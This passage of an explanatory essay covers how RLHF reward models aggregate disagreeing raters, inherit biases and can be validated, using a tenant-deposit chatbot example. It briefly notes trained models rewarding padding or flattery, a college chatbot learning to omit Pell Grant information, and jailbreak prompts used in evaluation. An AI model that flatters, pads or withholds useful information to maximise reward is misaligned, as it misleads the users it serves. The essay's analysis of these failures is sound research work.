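Better labels wouldn't remove this effect. Even if the company used the choices of tenants, 60% of whom want the direct answer, a β of 3 would make the chatbot give that answer 77% of the time.

### What happens when raters disagree

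A reward model gives each response one score, so it must combine the views of raters who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training combines them using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average win rate against all the others. The top-ranked response can differ from both the majority's choice and the response that does people the most good on average.

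Suppose ten tenants compare three answers about the wall. The numbers show how much each answer is worth to them.

| Response | Value to six tenants | Value to four tenants | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 60% |
| Cautious and brief | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Cautious and long-winded | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 20% |

The direct answer has by far the highest average benefit, and it beats each of the others by six votes to four. But the brief cautious answer beats the long-winded one by ten votes to none, which raises its average win rate to 70%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores the cautious answer 0.3 above the direct one and predicts that 58% of tenants prefer the cautious answer, but 60% prefer the direct one. If the company had left out the long-winded answer, the direct answer would have come first.

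The tenants could also change the result by lying. If the six who like the direct answer claimed to prefer the long-winded answer to the brief one, the brief answer's win rate would fall to 40% and the direct answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to lie whenever a company combines their choices this way.

A better analysis of the same votes can't always recover the average benefit. Suppose the direct answer had been worth only 2.5 to the six tenants instead of 10. They would still have ranked the answers in the same order, so every vote would be the same, but the brief cautious answer would have the higher average benefit, 2.4 compared with 1.9. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't contain enough information to tell such cases apart.

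The researchers illustrate the danger with an invented chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority has a little less to read, but poorer students may miss their best way to pay for college. Taking account of how strongly people feel would help in this case, but the researchers note that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

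The Borda ranking matches average benefit if raters' departures from the average are random and similar for every response. Occasional misreading fits this condition quite well, but disagreement about caution doesn't, because a tenant who dislikes one cautious answer will probably dislike the next.

The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, but most projects collect only a few comparisons per prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless variations and the data change as it learns. Real reward models may therefore depart from an exact Borda count, but a company's choice of which responses to compare is still likely to affect which one scores highest.

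### What studies of reward models have found

Reward models seem to reproduce their raters' priorities fairly well. Buyl and colleagues compared raters' priorities among the 21 principles with those of reward models and language models. The table gives the share of principle pairs that a model ranked in the opposite order from the raters.

| | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
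| Llama 3 reward model trained on these labels | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral reward model trained on these labels | 21% | 16% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 3 language model, before and after RLHF | 69%, then 71% | 51%, then 52% |
| Mistral language model, before and after RLHF | 39%, then 44% | 42%, then 48% |

The reward models also went against a consensus of principles less often than the human raters in Anthropic's data, at about 22% compared with 28.9%. One would expect this if some of the raters' departures were random and training averaged them out.

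Much of this agreement seems to disappear in the language models, which were no closer to the raters after training than before. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer raters' priorities. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about reward models, because they tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better. RLHF trains a model to write high-scoring responses, and a model could improve at that without getting better at judging responses. The Llama results are especially hard to interpret because, on Anthropic's data, Llama disagreed with the raters on more pairs than random rankings would, which is about half. Llama may have favored compliant answers or mishandled the question. Comparing what the models wrote before and after training would be a better test.

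Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked at what a reward model learns besides the intended values. They used Anthropic's 2022 dataset of 160,800 pairs and two versions of an open reward model, one trained without those labels and one trained with them. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were the targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", features the model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone.

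With other features held equal, the reward model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training on Anthropic's labels and 2.09 points higher afterwards, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to contradict the human label. Calling eloquence a spoiler, meaning a feature the model shouldn't reward, is a judgment about what users should want, since some of them presumably like well-written answers.

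After training, the reward model preferred the response that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs, including 8% where the earlier version had agreed with the human. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", which suggests that the model is at fault. But GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where it agreed both times. Some of the disputed labels may have been mistakes, and others may reflect a standard that the crowdworkers held and the two AI models didn't.

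Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which influences its scores along with the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. One-word answers are very different from advice about deposits, but the result suggests that the starting model has more influence where the labels give little guidance.

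*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) is the most direct study of whose opinions reward models match. Elle had seven open reward models score the possible answers to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of different groups. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is a perfect match. On a set of American opinion surveys, the models ranked demographic groups in a fairly similar order (average correlation 0.67) and came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education.

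Some groups may match the models better simply because their members disagree more. A reward model that scored all four answers to a question nearly the same would give each about 25%, which is close to the opinions of any evenly divided group. A better match with Southerners therefore doesn't mean the models favor their views. The study also can't show whether a match comes from the raters, the guideline or the starting model.

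### Why held-out accuracy can't reveal guideline capture

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training. If the same raters produced both sets of labels under the same guideline, the test measures how well the model predicts those raters. Suppose all the test pairs are like the one about the scuffed wall. A reward model that always ranks the cautious answer first will be 85% accurate, the best possible score, and will stay at 85% on labels from the following month or from new raters trained under the same guideline. But it will match tenants' own choices only 40% of the time, while a model that always ranks the direct answer first would match them 60% of the time.

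More test labels only make the 85% more precise. In the datasets that Parmar and colleagues studied, patterns from the instructions given to workers were about as common in the test questions as in the training questions. On DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers, a system trained only on questions with the pattern scored 75.7 on test questions that also had it and 31.8 on the rest. A test set containing only questions with the pattern would have hidden that weakness.

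High accuracy may not show that the model has understood the responses. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that saw only surface features of the text, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Public benchmarks don't solve capture either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) points out that the leading ones score responses by general standards such as correctness and helpfulness, and don't account for how preferences depend on the user.

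### A validity argument, one inference at a time

The educational researcher Michael Kane developed a way to organize evidence for a claim about test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning. The tester first states how people will interpret and use the scores, then lists the inferences that connect the scores to that interpretation and use, and looks for evidence about each one. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) stresses that if an early inference fails, the argument fails, even with good evidence for the later ones.

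For the part of the deposit project meant to represent tenants, the claim might be that tenants prefer the responses the reward model scores higher, so training on its scores will give them answers they prefer. That claim requires five inferences.

*From the label to the rater's judgment.* The label should record what the rater thought about the question she was asked. The evidence that it does is stronger if she usually makes the same choice when the pair returns in the opposite order, and if her written reasons refer to what the responses contain. Repeated items may not reveal that raters understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three could answer consistently while judging different things. The company should interview some raters about how they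 understood the question, and look for items on which groups of raters differ even though they agree on most others.

*From the rater's judgment to the pool's standard.* A reward model trained on different raters from the same pool should give nearly the same scores. To test this, the company can leave some raters out of training and see how well the model predicts their choices. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on choices by 1,113 PRISM participants and predicted those of 278 others with 64% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge because participants rated replies to their own prompts, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. Having several raters judge each test pair avoids this problem. The company should also leave the latest month of ratings out of training. If accuracy is lower on that month, anchor items can show whether the raters or the responses changed.

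*From the pool's standard to the intended population's.* Guideline capture shows up at this step. The company needs tenants' choices on the same pairs, collected as in the earlier comparison of raters with users. It should report the reward model's accuracy separately for contested pairs and for different groups of tenants, next to the best accuracy any fixed ranking could achieve. An accuracy of 40% where 60% was possible would invalidate the inference from the pool's standard to the tenants'. For the part of the project that applies the company's lawyer rule, the intended standard is the legal policy team's, so the company should compare the reward model with that team's own judgments on new cases.

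To check whether the reward model generalizes from the labeled responses to new prompts, the company can leave a whole topic out of training, such as disputes over pets, and compare the scores there with tenants' choices. It can also compare a response's scores before and after two kinds of edit. Adding bullet points to a correct answer shouldn't change its score much, but replacing the correct deadline for returning a deposit with a wrong one should. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on seven AI judges of scientific claims. When they set the judges to be similarly stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed after only 31.9% of those that should have. The company can also train a second reward model on the same labels from a different starting model. If the two models' scores differ mainly over tone or values, the labels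 haven't settled those questions.

A reward model can rank existing responses well and still be a poor guide for writing new ones, because training favors whatever scores highest, including padding or flattery. Raj cites research on personalized preferences in which reward models' accuracy on pairs correlated only weakly with how well the trained language models did (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31). The company should therefore have tenants compare the chatbot before and after training, at several strengths of training. If the reward keeps rising while tenants' preference for the new version stalls or falls, the reward model's scores are not a sound basis for training. The company should also report results by topic, because clearer recipes could produce an overall win even if advice about deposits got worse.

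In the scuffed-wall example, the evidence could support the other four inferences, but the claim about tenants would still be false because the inference from the pool to the population fails.

### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-adjusted ratings | Harsh raters who see different systems or topics | Any standard the whole pool shares |
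| Rater terms in the reward model | Raters who differ in consistency or priorities | Deciding whose settings to use for the chatbot |
| A separate score for each criterion | Conflicting goals mixed into one number | Deciding how much each criterion counts |
| A distribution in place of one score | Disagreement hidden behind an average | Views that no rater expressed |
| Reweighting to a user panel | A pool whose mix of views differs from users' | Views that few or no raters expressed |

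*Severity-adjusted ratings.* A project that trains on ratings should first adjust them using linked raters, and it also needs anchor items to adjust for drift. Raj tested a correction made after training. It fits a straight line for each rater to convert reward scores into that person's ratings, and pulls uncertain lines towards the average. On PRISM, the typical error in predicting a rating on the 100-point scale fell from 25.5 points to 23.3. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses stayed at 68.3%, because a rising straight line keeps the responses in the same order. Most of the improvement in rating error remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so much of the benefit came from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low ratings, not from knowing what they like.

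When a rater chooses between two responses, constant severity cancels out, so the useful rater terms describe her consistency, her criterion weights and any bias towards the first or second response. Without such information, conflicting labels can teach a model the wrong thing. In initial experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Stating the preference behind each pair helped to prevent this.

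A new user has no rater terms when the company puts the model to use, and demographics are a poor substitute. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics, and found that only gender was reliably linked to how people used the scale. It explained about 2% of the variation in how high or low their ratings were. The company can ask each user to rate some responses first, or use the average rater's terms, which brings back the pool's standard.

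*Separate scores.* Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what can go wrong when one score covers two goals. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and both together. They then tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
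|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

With separate scores for each criterion, a company can give harmlessness more weight on dangerous requests and helpfulness more weight elsewhere, without collecting new labels. OpenAI's rule-based rewards work partly this way. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and a guideline can bias the score for a single criterion as easily as an overall judgment.

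*Distributions.* Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, which is wider when raters would disagree more. In one version, the features of the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected that the combined labels followed conflicting standards, without data on which label belonged to which goal.

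A cautious company can also rank responses by the low end of their range. In another version of the model, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method favors whoever objects most strongly, and any other way of settling disagreements would also favor some people over others. It would also miss guideline capture, because when 85% of raters choose the cautious answer because of a shared rule, the model will predict that most people agree.

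Reweighting to a user panel uses tenants' choices to decide how much each rater's labels should count. The other four remedies can work entirely from raters' labels. Used that way, they would produce the same scores whether 60% of tenants wanted the direct answer or only 10% did.

Suppose 3 of 20 raters chose the direct answer and 60% of the panel did. To match the panel, each of those three needs a weight of 4, and each of the other 17 about 0.47. Three people would then have 60% of the total weight, and the 20 raters would give about as much information as eight equally weighted ones. The three might also be unusual in other ways, and their opinions about recipes or medical advice would count for more without good reason. If all 20 raters had followed the lawyer rule, no set of weights could match the panel.

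Combining separate scores with the panel's choices is usually safer. The deposit project could keep the lawyers' ratings for legal accuracy and use tenants' choices to estimate how much weight to give directness and caution. This needs far fewer tenant labels than training a whole reward model. The project should still collect enough to see whether the weights differ between simple questions, such as those about scuffed walls, and ones where a mistake could lead to a tenant losing their home.
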